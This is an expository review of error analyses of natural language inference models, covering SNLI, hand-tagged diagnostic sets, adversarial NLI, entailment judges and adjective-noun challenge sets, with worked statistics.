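# Phrase-level and world-knowledge errors in neural entailment models, and whether more data or new architectures fix them

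## The entailment task and the errors first reported in 2015

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It assumes the premise is true and labels the hypothesis *entailment* if it follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* otherwise. For example, the premise *A soccer game with multiple males playing* entails that some men are playing a sport. In older work, the task is called recognising textual entailment. An entailment model is any system that performs this task, whether a small trained classifier or a large language model that answers a prompt.

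Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) chose natural language inference (NLI) as a testing ground for systems that learn meaning from data, because nearly any question about what a sentence means can become a question about what follows from it. Their paper, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), the first collection of labelled sentence pairs large enough to train neural networks for the task. It also contains a short list of errors that their models had in common. In some, the models misjudged phrases that mean nearly the same thing, and in others the inference needed a fact about the world that neither sentence states. Bowman and colleagues expected more data, and closer attention to how sentences are put together, to help. Researchers have been testing that expectation since.

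*Follows* has a looser sense here than in logic. In his dissertation, *Modeling Natural Language Semantics in Learned Representations*, Bowman (2016) reprints the instructions for the people who checked SNLI's labels by comparing pairs of photo captions. The second caption was definitely correct if any photo that fits the first would also fit the second, definitely incorrect if no photo could fit both, and maybe correct otherwise. Write $P$ for the set of photos that the premise could caption and $H$ for the set that the hypothesis could caption. Entailment is then $P \subseteq H$, contradiction is $P \cap H = \varnothing$, and neutral is anything else. Checkers can't list these sets, so they imagine ordinary photos, and deciding what an ordinary photo looks like takes a good deal of common sense. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues say in the slides for a talk on the corpus, *A large annotated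 corpus of entailments and contradictions*, that its entailments are not logically strict.

### One event or two

Labeling a pair of sentences a contradiction requires the further assumption that both describe the same event. The premise *A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean* contradicts the hypothesis *A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean* only if both refer to the same sinking. If they may refer to different sinkings, both can be true and the label is neutral.

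Bowman and colleagues saw problems whether the two sentences were taken to describe the same event or different ones. If the events are different, almost the only sentences that can contradict each other are broad universal claims. If the event is the same, any two unrelated sentences contradict each other. In their example, Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court would contradict someone having a sandwich for lunch. The same problem arises with the things that sentences refer to. "A tourist visited New York" entails "a tourist visited the city" only if "the city" is New York.

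The labeling rule assumes that both sentences describe the same event, and using photo captions makes that assumption natural. A caption about an appointment ceremony and one about a man at lunch plainly belong to different photos, so labeling the pair a contradiction no longer seems absurd. Workers still have to do some guessing (one who sees the caption *A dog is lying in the grass* has to assume that only one dog is worth mentioning), but most pairs have a single defensible label under this rule.

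The same-event assumption causes errors when a model is used on text other than captions. One SNLI pair has a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, with the hypothesis that a man is driving down a lonely road. All five annotators marked it a contradiction. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, point out that without the same-event assumption the pair would probably be neutral. To measure the effect, they matched factual claims with Wikipedia sentences, most of them about something else, and labelled 1,143 such pairs by hand. A model they had trained on SNLI alone recognised only 22% of the neutral pairs, and only 8% of the pairs it called contradictions were real contradictions. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large language model given eight worked examples in its prompt, recognised 90% of the neutral pairs, but only 37% of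 the pairs it called contradictions were real ones. These error rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose pairs that another entailment model had already labelled "entailment" or "contradiction". Still, a model trained on SNLI evidently learns the same-event assumption, and some of its strange answers come from that assumption rather than from misunderstanding the words.

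### How the authors built the corpus

Before 2015, hand-labelled entailment data sets were small. Those from the main series of public challenges had fewer than a thousand examples each, and the largest alternative, SICK, had 4,500 training pairs. SNLI has 570,152 pairs, of which Bowman and colleagues set aside 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing.

Most of the premises are captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photos. About 4,000 pairs from a pilot study use captions from another image collection. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave *There are animals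 outdoors* as a true example, puppies running to catch a stick as a possible one, and pets sitting on a couch as a false one. Workers were told to use only the caption and what they knew about the world, so the task involved background knowledge from the start. About 2,500 people took part, and they were paid an average of about 16 cents for each set of three captions. Workers therefore wrote each hypothesis to fit a label chosen in advance, such as contradiction.

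For roughly a tenth of the corpus, 56,951 pairs, four more workers each chose a label without knowing the first. A pair received a "gold" label if at least three of the five labels agreed. This happened for 98% of the pairs, but all five labels agreed for only 58%. The experiments excluded the pairs with no majority. Later studies of human judgement examined this disagreement.

Captions are a narrow kind of text. Bowman (2016) notes in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, a post on the Stanford group's website, that tense, reasoning about timelines, opinions and beliefs hardly occur in SNLI. The hypotheses are also short, averaging 8.3 words against 14.1 for the premises.

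### Kinds of entailment model

A *sentence encoder* turns each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) independently of the other sentence. A small classifier then takes the two vectors and outputs a label. The simplest encoder adds up the vectors of the individual words, which are derived from statistics about which words appear near each other in a large body of text. A recurrent network instead processes the words one at a time and updates an internal state after each. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with gates that control what the state keeps and drops. All sentence encoders are limited because they must compress the whole premise into a fixed-size vector without any information about the hypothesis.

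Models that align words across the two sentences remove that limitation. *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention* (Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2015) uses one LSTM to process the premise and a second to process the hypothesis, starting from the first one's final state. It then adds attention, which assigns a weight to every premise word, with the weights summing to one. If the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{Y}$ represent the premise words and $\alpha$ holds the weights, the model uses the weighted summary $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{Y}\alpha^{T}$. The most accurate version computes new weights for each word of the hypothesis, so it can match "rides" in one sentence with "riding" in the other. Accuracy on SNLI's test pairs was 80.9% without attention, 82.3% with one set of weights and 83.5% with a set for each hypothesis word.

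*Pretrained transformers* use attention throughout, among all the words of both sentences at once. They are pretrained to predict words in a large amount of unlabelled text, then fine-tuned on labelled examples of the task itself, so they have already learned a good deal of language before training on SNLI. The results table on the Stanford NLP Group's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* lists an early pretrained transformer at 89.9% in 2018 and a later one at 93.1% in 2021.

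*Prompted language models* work from a description of the task in words, without further training on NLI pairs. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026), the prompt tells the model that it is an inference classifier and must reply with a single word, one of the three labels. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting, or few-shot prompting if the prompt also contains some solved examples. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested four families of openly available models on three other NLI data sets. They found that when the prompt contained a single example, its label changed the results of most models, and an example of entailment worked best. On SNLI, *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports about 90% accuracy for Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, against 94.7% for the best model with further training on the task.

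### The 2015 baselines

Bowman and colleagues had only the simplest of these available. Their neural models all encoded each sentence as a vector of 100 numbers and passed the vectors to a three-layer classifier. They compared these models with a conventional classifier that used hand-designed features. Some features recorded only the difference in length between the sentences or how many words they shared. Others recorded each word and two-word sequence in the hypothesis, and each pairing of a premise word with a hypothesis word of the same part of speech, along with similar pairings of two-word sequences.

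| Model | Accuracy on SNLI test pairs |
|---|---|
| Feature classifier, all features | 78.2% |
| Feature classifier without pairings of two-word sequences | 71.6% |
| Feature classifier without any features for particular words | 50.4% |
| Sentence encoder: LSTM | 77.6% |
| Sentence encoder: sum of word vectors | 75.3% |
| Sentence encoder: plain recurrent network | 72.2% |

Random guessing would score about 33%. The LSTM's score varied by up to half a point between evaluations, so the feature classifier's 0.6-point lead means little. The sum-of-words model did surprisingly well, trailing the LSTM by only 2.3 points. It ignores word order, so it gives *A man bit a dog* and *A dog bit a man* the same vector. It seems that a model can classify most SNLI pairs correctly from which words occur, without using their order.

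### The errors

The authors then looked at what their models got wrong, and described a handful of cases.

The models often wrongly answered neutral when the label depended on a relation between single words, such as *beach* to *surf* or *sprinter* to *runner*. These word pairs were common in the training data, and the models also started from word vectors trained on a much larger body of text.

In another case, involving whole phrases, the models predicted contradiction for the premise *A male is placing an order in a deli* and the hypothesis *A man buying a sandwich at a deli*.

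Other pairs required facts from outside the text. *A race car driver leaps from a burning car* entails that a race car driver is escaping danger, but both the feature classifier and the LSTM predicted neutral. All the models also wrongly predicted that *A young girl throws sand toward the ocean* entails that a girl can't stand the ocean. The paper suggests that "throws" and "can't stand" may appear in similar contexts, and that the models may have used this association as a shortcut.

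The last cases reverse who does what. All the models gave the wrong label when the premise had a woman preparing ingredients for a bowl of soup and the hypothesis was *A soup bowl prepares a woman*. They also judged that a man had bitten a dog when the premise had a German shepherd biting a man in padded arm protection. Bowman and colleagues attribute these errors to a habit of caption writers, who usually make the main thing in the photo the subject. The workers who wrote hypotheses tended to keep the same subject. A model can therefore do well in training by assuming that the two sentences have parallel structure, but it will then fail on the rare pairs without it.

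These cases illustrate three kinds of inference. A **word-level inference** depends on the relation between two words. For example, anyone who knows the words "sprinter" and "runner" knows that every sprinter is a runner. A **phrase-level inference** depends on how expressions of several words relate, and no single pair of words settles it. Placing an order and buying something are related in this way, as are the soup bowl sentences, which share most of their words but combine them differently. A **world-knowledge inference** requires a fact that neither sentence states about how things or events usually go, such as that burning cars are dangerous to sit in.

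Bowman later showed that such facts can be made explicit by writing them as extra premises. In one SNLI example, the premise describes two children in tan coats embracing, and the hypothesis describes two kids running down a highway. The label is contradiction, but reaching it requires adding that people who embrace face each other, that runners move in the direction they face, and that two people in an embrace cannot move in different directions. If the children were *holding hands* instead of *embracing*, the first fact would no longer apply, so the label might well change to neutral. These added premises are facts about bodies that a dictionary would not list under *embrace*.

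The deli pair is harder to classify as a phrase-level or world-knowledge error. Reaching the hypothesis takes two inferences. The first, that whoever places an order buys something, is close to being part of what the phrase means. The second, that the thing bought is a sandwich, relies on knowing what people usually buy at delis, which also sell cheese and salads. A strict checker would call the pair neutral, and a relaxed one would call it entailment. The 2015 paper does not choose between these labels and records only that "contradiction" is wrong. The pair therefore cannot show whether the models misunderstood the phrase or lacked knowledge about delis.

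The other examples also mix word meaning with world knowledge. Surf is not a kind of beach, but is linked to beaches because waves break on shores, which is geography as much as vocabulary. The 2015 paper discusses the girl and the ocean alongside world knowledge, but "can't stand" is an idiom, and a model that did not know its meaning would fail however much it knew about girls and oceans. Later researchers have drawn the line elsewhere. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) separates explicit entailments, which follow from word meaning, paraphrase and syntax, from implied ones, which take an extra step such as world knowledge, logical reasoning or figurative language. It classes 9.33% of SNLI as implied entailments. Bowman tagged 100 test pairs by hand and found that 17 were entailments that needed world knowledge, a higher share even though his category was narrower. Part of that gap may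 be chance in so small a sample, but much of it probably comes from differences in what each counts as the meaning of a word.

### The proposed remedies, and what the list could not show

Bowman and colleagues briefly suggested several remedies. One was more data, since accuracy was still rising with the number of training examples at the full size of the corpus, slightly more steeply for the LSTM than for the feature classifier. They also expected networks of much higher capacity to be worth trying. They recommended more attention to compositional semantics, or how the meaning of a whole comes from its parts and their arrangement, for errors like the deli pair. They thought a model with explicit information about syntactic or semantic structure should do better on the soup bowl and the bitten dog. They proposed nothing specific for the burning car, remarking only that such problems "run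 deeper".

The case for more data rests on overall accuracy, not on any of these errors, and one of them counts against it. If a model still misjudges *beach* and *surf* after seeing the two together many times, more examples of the same sort may not fix the error. The case for structure also has a gap, because an LSTM processes words in order and could in principle have distinguished who bit whom. It failed to, and the paper's explanation, that captions reward assuming the sentences are parallel, points to the training data at least as much as to the architecture.

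The list was also anecdotal. The authors did not say how many errors they had examined or how they had picked these, and they gave no counts. Six or seven striking pairs show that such errors happen, but not how often they happen or which kind reduces accuracy the most.

The following year, Bowman reported that, in a random sample of 100 test pairs, 49 required commonsense background knowledge and 28 had a relation between two words that played a key part. A pair could fall into both groups. (His earlier post gives 47 and 28 for what appears to be the same sample, so his tagging seems to have changed slightly.) A newer and larger LSTM, which scored 80.6% on the whole test set, classified 65% of the commonsense pairs and 64% of the word-relation pairs correctly. Four other encoders, three of them built around the sentence's grammatical structure, also did markedly worse on both groups than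 overall, with the best reaching 69% on the first and 71% on the second.

The standard error is about 7 points on 49 pairs and about 9 on 28, so the shortfall from the overall score is probably real, but the samples are too small to rank the two kinds of error. There is no figure for phrase-level inference because Bowman's only tag for it was idioms, which appeared in two of the hundred pairs.

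## Errors sorted by hand into types

Later researchers kept Bowman's method of tagging test pairs and applied it to larger samples. Someone reads each test pair, decides what inferences a person would need to reach the label, and attaches a tag for each one. A model's score on a tag $t$ is then its accuracy on the pairs with that tag:

$$\mathrm{acc}(t)=\frac{\text{pairs tagged } t \text{ that the model labels correctly}}{\text{pairs tagged } t}$$

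Tagging the pairs by hand is slow, but it only has to happen once, and anyone can then score a new model on them. The results depend heavily on who tagged the pairs and how they defined the categories.

### Lists of knowledge types

The first lists did not include scores. Clark took about 20 pairs from the fifth public textual entailment challenge (RTE-5) for *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?* (2018), a working note he had written in 2010. He ignored what a system could get by matching words between the two texts and asked what a reader would need to know about the world to infer the hypothesis. He conceded that systems relying on such knowledge had not done well in the challenges.

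LoBue and Yates (2011), in *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, did this more systematically. They dropped the RTE-5 pairs labeled "unknown" and those that a reader could settle with knowledge of language plus WordNet, a database of relations between words. That left 108 of 600 pairs. For each pair, one of them wrote a step-by-step path from the text to the label, and this work took more than three months. In one pair, a woman has four of her octuplets at home along with her six other children, and the hypothesis is that she has 14 children. The path needs the extra facts that octuplets are eight children and that 8 + 6 = 14.

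The 108 paths used 221 such facts, and 20 categories covered 215 of them. Five undergraduates who were new to the field then sorted the facts into the categories. To measure how well they agreed, LoBue and Yates used Fleiss's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P$ is the agreement observed and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Overall it was 0.678. For geography, the largest category at 16.5% of the facts, it was 0.927, and for arithmetic 0.968. It fell to 0.267 for cultural or situational knowledge, such as that a half-hour drive counts as near. Facts that someone could look up were easy to sort, and loose expectations about ordinary life were not. The burning car from 2015 would probably go under cause and effect, with a middling 0.591.

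This list of world knowledge also includes phrase meaning. The "Definition" category covers any explanation of a word or phrase and accounts for 7.8% of the facts, so *placing an order means buying something* could count as a fact about the world. LoBue and Yates estimated that the kinds of knowledge familiar from existing databases made up only about 40% of what their paths needed. They also warned that another path to the same label might need different facts.

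### Tags on MultiNLI

MultiNLI, SNLI's successor, has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten kinds of written and spoken English, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) tagged its development pairs automatically. They used a parser to find features like pronouns and comparatives, and keyword lists to find the rest, so any pair containing the word *if* is tagged as a conditional, whether or not the condition affects the label. No tag covers paraphrase or world knowledge.

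Williams and colleagues trained three models on MultiNLI. A sum of word vectors scored about 65%, an LSTM that reads in both directions 67%, and ESIM, an LSTM model with attention between the sentences, 72%. For most tags, accuracy on the tagged pairs was within three points of these scores. Comparatives and superlatives were a little harder than average for all three models, and negation was a little easier. But 48% of the pairs with a negation are contradictions, so a model can improve its score by treating *not* as a sign of contradiction. Williams and colleagues suspected that their models did this.

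In *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017) tagged 1,000 development pairs, mostly by hand, for a competition between sentence encoders. One tag marks close paraphrases, such as *Uh, lets see* and *Let us look*. It applies to 5% of the pairs from genres in the training data and 7% of the pairs from other genres. The baseline LSTM got 78% of these paraphrases right in the training genres and 81% in the others, compared with about 67% of all pairs. A deeper LSTM got 78% and 89%, compared with about 74% overall.

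Models were almost bound to score well on pairs tagged as paraphrases, so these numbers are weak evidence that paraphrase is easy. Close paraphrases entail each other, so nearly every pair with the tag must have the label *entailment*, and a model that answers "entailment" whenever two sentences look alike will do well. The tagged pairs would reveal the deli error, in which models found a contradiction between phrases that are close in meaning, but not the opposite error of accepting a phrase that only looks like a paraphrase.

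The groups are also small, about 25 and 35 pairs if the thousand pairs divide evenly between the two kinds of genre. Nangia and colleagues found that none of the more frequent tags marked pairs that were dramatically harder or easier than the rest. Among the rarer tags, they noted that all the systems did relatively poorly on reasoning about quantity or time. They had no tag for world knowledge, although they thought that many MultiNLI pairs needed a good deal of it.

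### The GLUE diagnostic set

Another approach is to write pairs to fit the tags. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) did this in *GLUE*, as part of a larger collection of tests for language-understanding models. For each phenomenon on a list, they found a real sentence from news, Reddit, Wikipedia or academic papers that could easily be made to show it, and edited the sentence in two ways to get a pair with nearly the same words. They labelled each pair in both directions, which gave about 1,100 examples. Two classifiers that saw only the hypothesis scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to guessing, so the hypothesis wording alone is little help in predicting the label.

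The tags form four groups: word meaning, predicate-argument structure, logic and knowledge. Predicate-argument structure covers who does what to whom, including rewordings such as active to passive. The soup bowl and bitten dog examples would belong in this group. Knowledge divides into common sense and world knowledge.

Because 42% of the examples are entailments, a model could reach 42% accuracy by always giving that answer. Wang and colleagues therefore scored models with a correlation coefficient for three labels,

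$$R_3=\frac{c\,s-\sum_k p_k t_k}{\sqrt{\left(s^2-\sum_k p_k^2\right)\left(s^2-\sum_k t_k^2\right)}},$$

where $s$ is the number of examples, $c$ the number the model gets right, $p_k$ how often it answers label $k$, and $t_k$ how often $k$ is the right label. Answers that ignore the sentences score about 0 and perfect answers score 1. Six language-processing researchers averaged 0.80 on a sample of 100 examples. The best model of 2018 scored 0.28. The table gives three of the models, with scores multiplied by 100.

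| Model (2018) | All examples | Predicate-argument structure | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way LSTM | 21 | 24 | 16 |
| The same, with attention and ELMo (word vectors from a pretrained language model) | 28 | 35 | 14 |
| Two-way LSTM trained on all the GLUE tasks, with CoVe (word vectors from a translation model) | 18 | 11 | 27 |

Wang and colleagues advise comparing models within a group of tags but not comparing scores across groups, because they picked the examples by hand and one group may contain harder ones. Between the first two rows, attention and pretrained vectors raised the structure score by 11 points but did not improve the knowledge score. That would fit the guess from 2015 that better architectures fix errors of structure while world knowledge "runs deeper". In the third row, however, the knowledge score rose by 11 points and the structure score fell by 13, with no obvious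 explanation, which is a reason for caution.

Wang and colleagues also read through some of the errors and found that the models with attention had learned to treat deleting a word, or replacing it with a more general one, as a sign of entailment. This works in plain statements, but negation reverses the direction of entailment. For example, "the timing of the meeting has not been considered" entails "the timing of the meeting has not been set", but not the reverse. The models often got the direction wrong in such pairs.

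### TaxiNLI and the size of a category

In *TaxiNLI*, Joshi, Aditya and colleagues (2020) tagged 10,071 existing MultiNLI pairs, ten times as many as the 2017 competition sample. They hired two people without special knowledge of language or logic and trained them individually. For each pair, the two filled in a questionnaire on whether the premise was enough to judge the hypothesis, and then on which of 15 kinds of reasoning or outside knowledge was needed.

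"Syntactic" is the closest type to phrase-level inference, since it covers paraphrases as well as changes of grammar. One example is the pair *Anakin was an excellent pilot* and *The piloting skills of Anakin were excellent*. "World" covers named people and places, events and specialist subjects. It would include knowing that Michelle Obama was living in the White House legally in 2009. "Taxonomic" covers category membership, such as a piano being a musical instrument.

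The two annotators both tagged 600 of the pairs, and their agreement was poor, with an average kappa of 0.226. The average overlap between their labels, measured as the number of categories both chose for a pair divided by the number either chose, was 0.241. Joshi and colleagues call this reasonable, which seems generous. LoBue and Yates's students had much higher agreement, but their task was easier because someone had already written out the fact and they only had to name its type. Agreement in *TaxiNLI* was weakest for the syntactic, relational and world categories, two of which are the closest to the 2015 errors.

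Overall accuracy on the standard MultiNLI development pairs rose from 51% for a word-counting classifier to 72% for ESIM, then to 85% and 92% for the pretrained transformers BERT-base and RoBERTa-large. BERT improved on the word-counting classifier most in the lexical and syntactic categories. Joshi and colleagues judged that performance was still quite poor on pairs that needed world knowledge or reasoning about time.

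The labels may explain part of this pattern. Most of the syntactic pairs are entailments, and Joshi and colleagues noticed that models tended to do well on categories in which one label dominates. Many neutral pairs ended up in the "causal" category because the hypothesis supplied a motive that the premise didn't mention, such as that a man targeted Roosevelt *in order to gain political favor*. A model that rarely answers "neutral" would score poorly on the causal category even if it reasoned well about causes.

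The taxonomic category has another problem, which is that it holds only 19 pairs: nine entailments, seven contradictions and three neutral. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless remark on a sharp drop in BERT's accuracy there. To see how little 19 pairs can show, suppose a model labels 14 of them correctly, or 73.7%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.737\times 0.263}{19}}\approx 0.10,$$

or ten percentage points. A 95% confidence interval (calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from 51% to 88%. BERT's overall accuracy of 85% falls inside it. Even a model whose true accuracy on taxonomic pairs was 85% would get 14 or fewer right about 15% of the time, just from the luck of which 19 pairs the annotators happened to find. Cutting the standard error to two points would take about 485 pairs.

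### Adversarial NLI

For Adversarial NLI, people wrote hypotheses to fool a model, in three rounds with a stronger model each time. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) report tags for all 3,200 development pairs. A linguist with a decade's experience spent several hundred hours tagging them, using 40 tags, and a second expert tagged 200 pairs as a check. They attached a tag only if the phenomenon helped to decide the label, so a pair containing *if* did not get a tag for that word alone.

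The two experts agreed on 92% of decisions about the broad tags and 75% of decisions about the narrower ones. Williams and colleagues compare these figures with a chance rate of 50%, but chance agreement is much higher for a rare tag. If each expert applied a tag to a random 5% of pairs, they would agree on about 90%, nearly always because neither had applied the tag.

Two tags come closest to phrase-level inference. "Idioms" applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs in every round, and "syntactic" covers changes in who does what, as when *Bill bit John* becomes *John got bitten*. World knowledge falls under a broad "reasoning" tag for inferences that draw on something outside the pair, which applies to 58% of the pairs in the first round and 64% in the third. A narrower tag, "facts", rises from 19% to about 25%.

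For each tag, Williams and colleagues reported the average probability that a model assigned to the correct label, rather than accuracy. A model that divided its probability equally among the three labels would average 0.33. The table shows the averages for pairs tagged "reasoning".

| Model | Round 1 pairs | Round 2 pairs | Round 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, the model to fool in round 1 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
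| RoBERTa-large, the model to fool in round 2 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa-large, the model to fool in round 3 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The model that people were trying to fool scores lowest in each column, and the same is true of most of the other broad tags. A low score therefore reflects how the pairs were collected as much as how hard the inference is. The later models had also trained on pairs from the earlier rounds, which helps to explain their high scores on those rounds.

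Differences between tags are smaller. Over all three rounds, the last RoBERTa model averaged 0.52 on numerical pairs, 0.45 on reasoning and 0.41 on pairs that require working out who or what an expression refers to. Among the reasoning pairs, it did best when the hypothesis described something likely, followed by containment (such as New York City being on the East Coast), "facts" and matters of opinion. About half of the reasoning pairs are neutral, so this tag also overlaps with one label.

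These scores are from 2020, when GPT-3, then a very large language model, did little better than chance on Adversarial NLI. They may not describe current models.

### What a wrong answer leaves open

One pair from Adversarial NLI shows why even a careful tag may not identify the cause of an error. The premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that is a remake of a 1978 film. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 years old and 15 years old. In 2019, when someone wrote the pair, this followed, because both films have that title. The model answered "contradiction". The annotator tagged the pair for facts, numbers, ages and wordplay, and any of these might be to blame. The model may not have known the year, or may have got the subtraction wrong. It may also have missed that the title refers to two films, and decided that nothing can have two ages. A researcher could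 start to tell these apart by adding the year to the premise and asking again, but a tag only records that the pair needed all of it. (The label has since expired, as the films are now 48 and 22 years old.)

People also confuse neighbouring categories. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts people's explanations for their labels into two broad groups, those that rely on the text and those that rely on world knowledge, each with finer types. Its annotators agreed well on most types, but tended to confuse factual with inferential knowledge, and semantic with syntactic explanations. In each case, the two types belong to the same broad group. People may be more reliable at telling whether a label rests on the text or on world knowledge than at saying what kind of knowledge it required, although the weak agreement on "world" in *TaxiNLI* suggests otherwise.

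### Entailment judges in use

Entailment models now often serve as judges of whether a source supports a claim. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) use one to measure what language models know. A language model lists facts about a person, place or thing. For each fact, the judge reads the ten most relevant passages from reference texts, each up to 500 characters long, and decides whether they entail the fact, contradict it or do neither. The judge also checks whether the model's list covers the facts in the references. Giordano and Razniewski compared seven models as judges and chose Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model.

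They compared the judge with human ratings on 100 facts in each direction. It agreed with people on 84% of the facts checked against passages and 75% of those checked against the model's list. The nine-point gap has a standard error of nearly six points, so it may be due to chance. They mention that language models passed 92% in 2024 on FEVER, a similar test of checking claims. Some of their judge's disagreement with people may also come from errors in the human ratings.

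Giordano and Razniewski ran two control tests on the judge. It accepted 91.5% of facts taken from the Wikipedia articles themselves. Some of the remaining 8.5% may be due to the model that extracted the facts or the search step that had to find the right passages, rather than the judge. It accepted only 2.2% of facts made plainly wrong by swapping in a value from another entity, such as someone else's birth date. The swap does not test the harder case of a claim that nearly paraphrases its source but changes the meaning, where a reliance on overlap like that of the GLUE models would cause errors.

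Earlier work on judging Wikipedia claims found a different weakness: models too readily label a claim as contradicted when the passage is about something else. Better search and a prompt that defines "neutral" clearly may reduce that error. The prompt for *Beyond Questions* defines a fact as neutral if its truth "cannot be determined from the passages alone". Suppose a passage gives someone's birthplace as Lyon and the claim is that she was born in France. A person would accept the claim, but the passage may not say that Lyon is in France. "Neutral" would be a world-knowledge error on SNLI but the right answer under a strict reading of this prompt, so a judge that used its own knowledge of geography to accept the claim would be wrong.

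## Tests that isolate phrase meaning

Hand-attached tags leave the cause of a wrong answer open. A challenge set is a test set that narrows down the possible causes, usually through small controlled edits. Its authors change a word or a phrase, keep the rest fixed, and check whether a model's answer changes when it should. For phrase-level inference, a common subject is an adjective with its noun, which is about the smallest phrase there is. (The deli pair turns on verb phrases, which have a test set of their own, Levy/Holt, that researchers have used mainly to study background knowledge.)

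### Adding one adjective

Pavlick and Callison-Burch (2016), in *Most babies are little and most problems are huge*, built a test in which the hypothesis is the premise with one adjective added. Later researchers call it AddOne. The model has to decide whether the longer sentence follows from the premise. If a bill is subject to approval by parliament, then the *entire* bill is. But if the economy is improving, it doesn't follow that the *local* economy is.

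Pavlick and Callison-Burch point out that not every adjective simply narrows its noun, as *brown dog* narrows *dog*. A possible solution may not be a solution, a former senator is not a senator, and an alleged criminal may not be a criminal. Many earlier systems assumed that adjectives only narrow their nouns. Pavlick and Callison-Burch inserted adjectives into sentences from news, photo captions, internet forums and fiction, and kept 5,560 pairs on which at least two of three annotators gave the same score. In the captions, the adjective nearly always narrowed the noun. In the forum posts, 36% of the adjective-noun phrases picked out the same things as the noun alone.

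Even a test that changes a single word draws on background knowledge. Annotators tended to accept an added adjective if it described a typical example of the noun, so they inferred *little baby* from *baby*, but not *little control* from *control*. The rest of the sentence mattered too. Adding *deadly* to "the attack killed at least 12 civilians" adds no information, because the sentence already says that people died. When the premise had Bush travelling to Michigan to make remarks on the economy, annotators judged that *the Japanese economy* contradicted it, since he would have little reason to discuss Japan's economy there.

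The test set has 387 pairs with two labels, entailed and not entailed, and about 85% of them are not entailed. A model can therefore score 85% without looking at the sentences, and the table also gives the $F_1$ score for the entailed pairs. For any label,

$$F_1=\frac{2c}{m+t},$$

where $m$ is how often the model gives the label, $t$ is how often it is the right label, and $c$ is how often the two coincide.

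| System on AddOne | Accuracy | $F_1$ on entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | 0.73 |
| Most common training label for each adjective | 92.2% | 0.68 |
| Always "not entailed" | 85.3% | 0 |
| Recurrent network (2016) | 87.3% | 0.51 |
| BERT, usual fine-tuning (2021) | 14.7% | 0.26 |
| BERT, classifier on the noun and adjective vectors (2021) | 91.2% | 0.70 |

The recurrent network was the best system Pavlick and Callison-Burch tried, but it was only two points better than always giving the same answer. An LSTM trained first on SNLI's half a million pairs and then on AddOne did no better. A table listing the usual label for each adjective would have beaten all of these systems.

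The BERT results come from Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021), in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*. The usual way to fine-tune BERT is to train a classifier on a single vector that represents the whole input. On AddOne, this produced a model that predicted "entailed" for every pair. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when the classifier instead used the vectors for the noun in the shorter sentence and the adjective in the longer one.

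That is close to human accuracy, but a table of adjectives gets nearly the same score. The phrases in the test set do not occur in the training set, but many of the adjectives do, so BERT may have learned little more than which adjectives people usually accept. Apidianaki and Garí Soler also tested BERT on adjectives that never appeared in training. The task was to decide whether an adjective describes a typical property of a noun, as *red* does for strawberries, and half the answers were yes. BERT got about 70% right. This figure isn't directly comparable to the AddOne score because the tasks differ, but it is far from full mastery of adjectives.

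### Red vehicles and small animals

Knowing that a car is a vehicle and that a red car is a car lets a person conclude that a red car is a red vehicle. The same steps fail for *small*, because a small elephant is not a small animal. Bertolini, Weeds and Weir (2022), in *Testing Large Language Models on Compositionality and Inference with Phrase-Level Adjective-Noun Entailment*, turned this contrast into a data set called PLANE. They sorted 312 adjectives into three classes and generated about 1.9 million items from rules:

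| Phrase | Same noun | Broader category | Adjective with broader category |
|---|---|---|---|
| *red car* | a car: yes | a vehicle: yes | a red vehicle: yes |
| *small elephant* | an elephant: yes | an animal: yes | a small animal: no |
| *fake gun* | a gun: no | a weapon: no | a fake weapon: yes |

In the first test, six pretrained transformers, versions of BERT and RoBERTa, received a prompt with two solved examples and filled in a blank with a word such as *good* or *poor*. Average $F_1$ scores ran from 53 to 62 out of 100. RoBERTa-large scored 99 on adjectives like *red* but only 41 on adjectives like *small*. The 99 means little because the right answer for *red* is always yes, and the models tended to repeat the label of the two examples whenever these agreed. Models trained further on ordinary sentence-level NLI also did poorly. But a BERT model trained on PLANE itself did well even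 on test items unlike those in its training set, so the other models' failures don't show that the architecture can't make the inference.

The rules produce some debatable labels. Under the rule for *small*, a small mouse is not a small animal, even though any mouse is a small animal. Bertolini and colleagues accept this label because they wanted to test what follows without world knowledge, and they argue that people infer that a small mouse is a small animal only from what they know about mice. A model that used this knowledge would therefore be marked wrong.

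### Larger and newer models on the adjective tests

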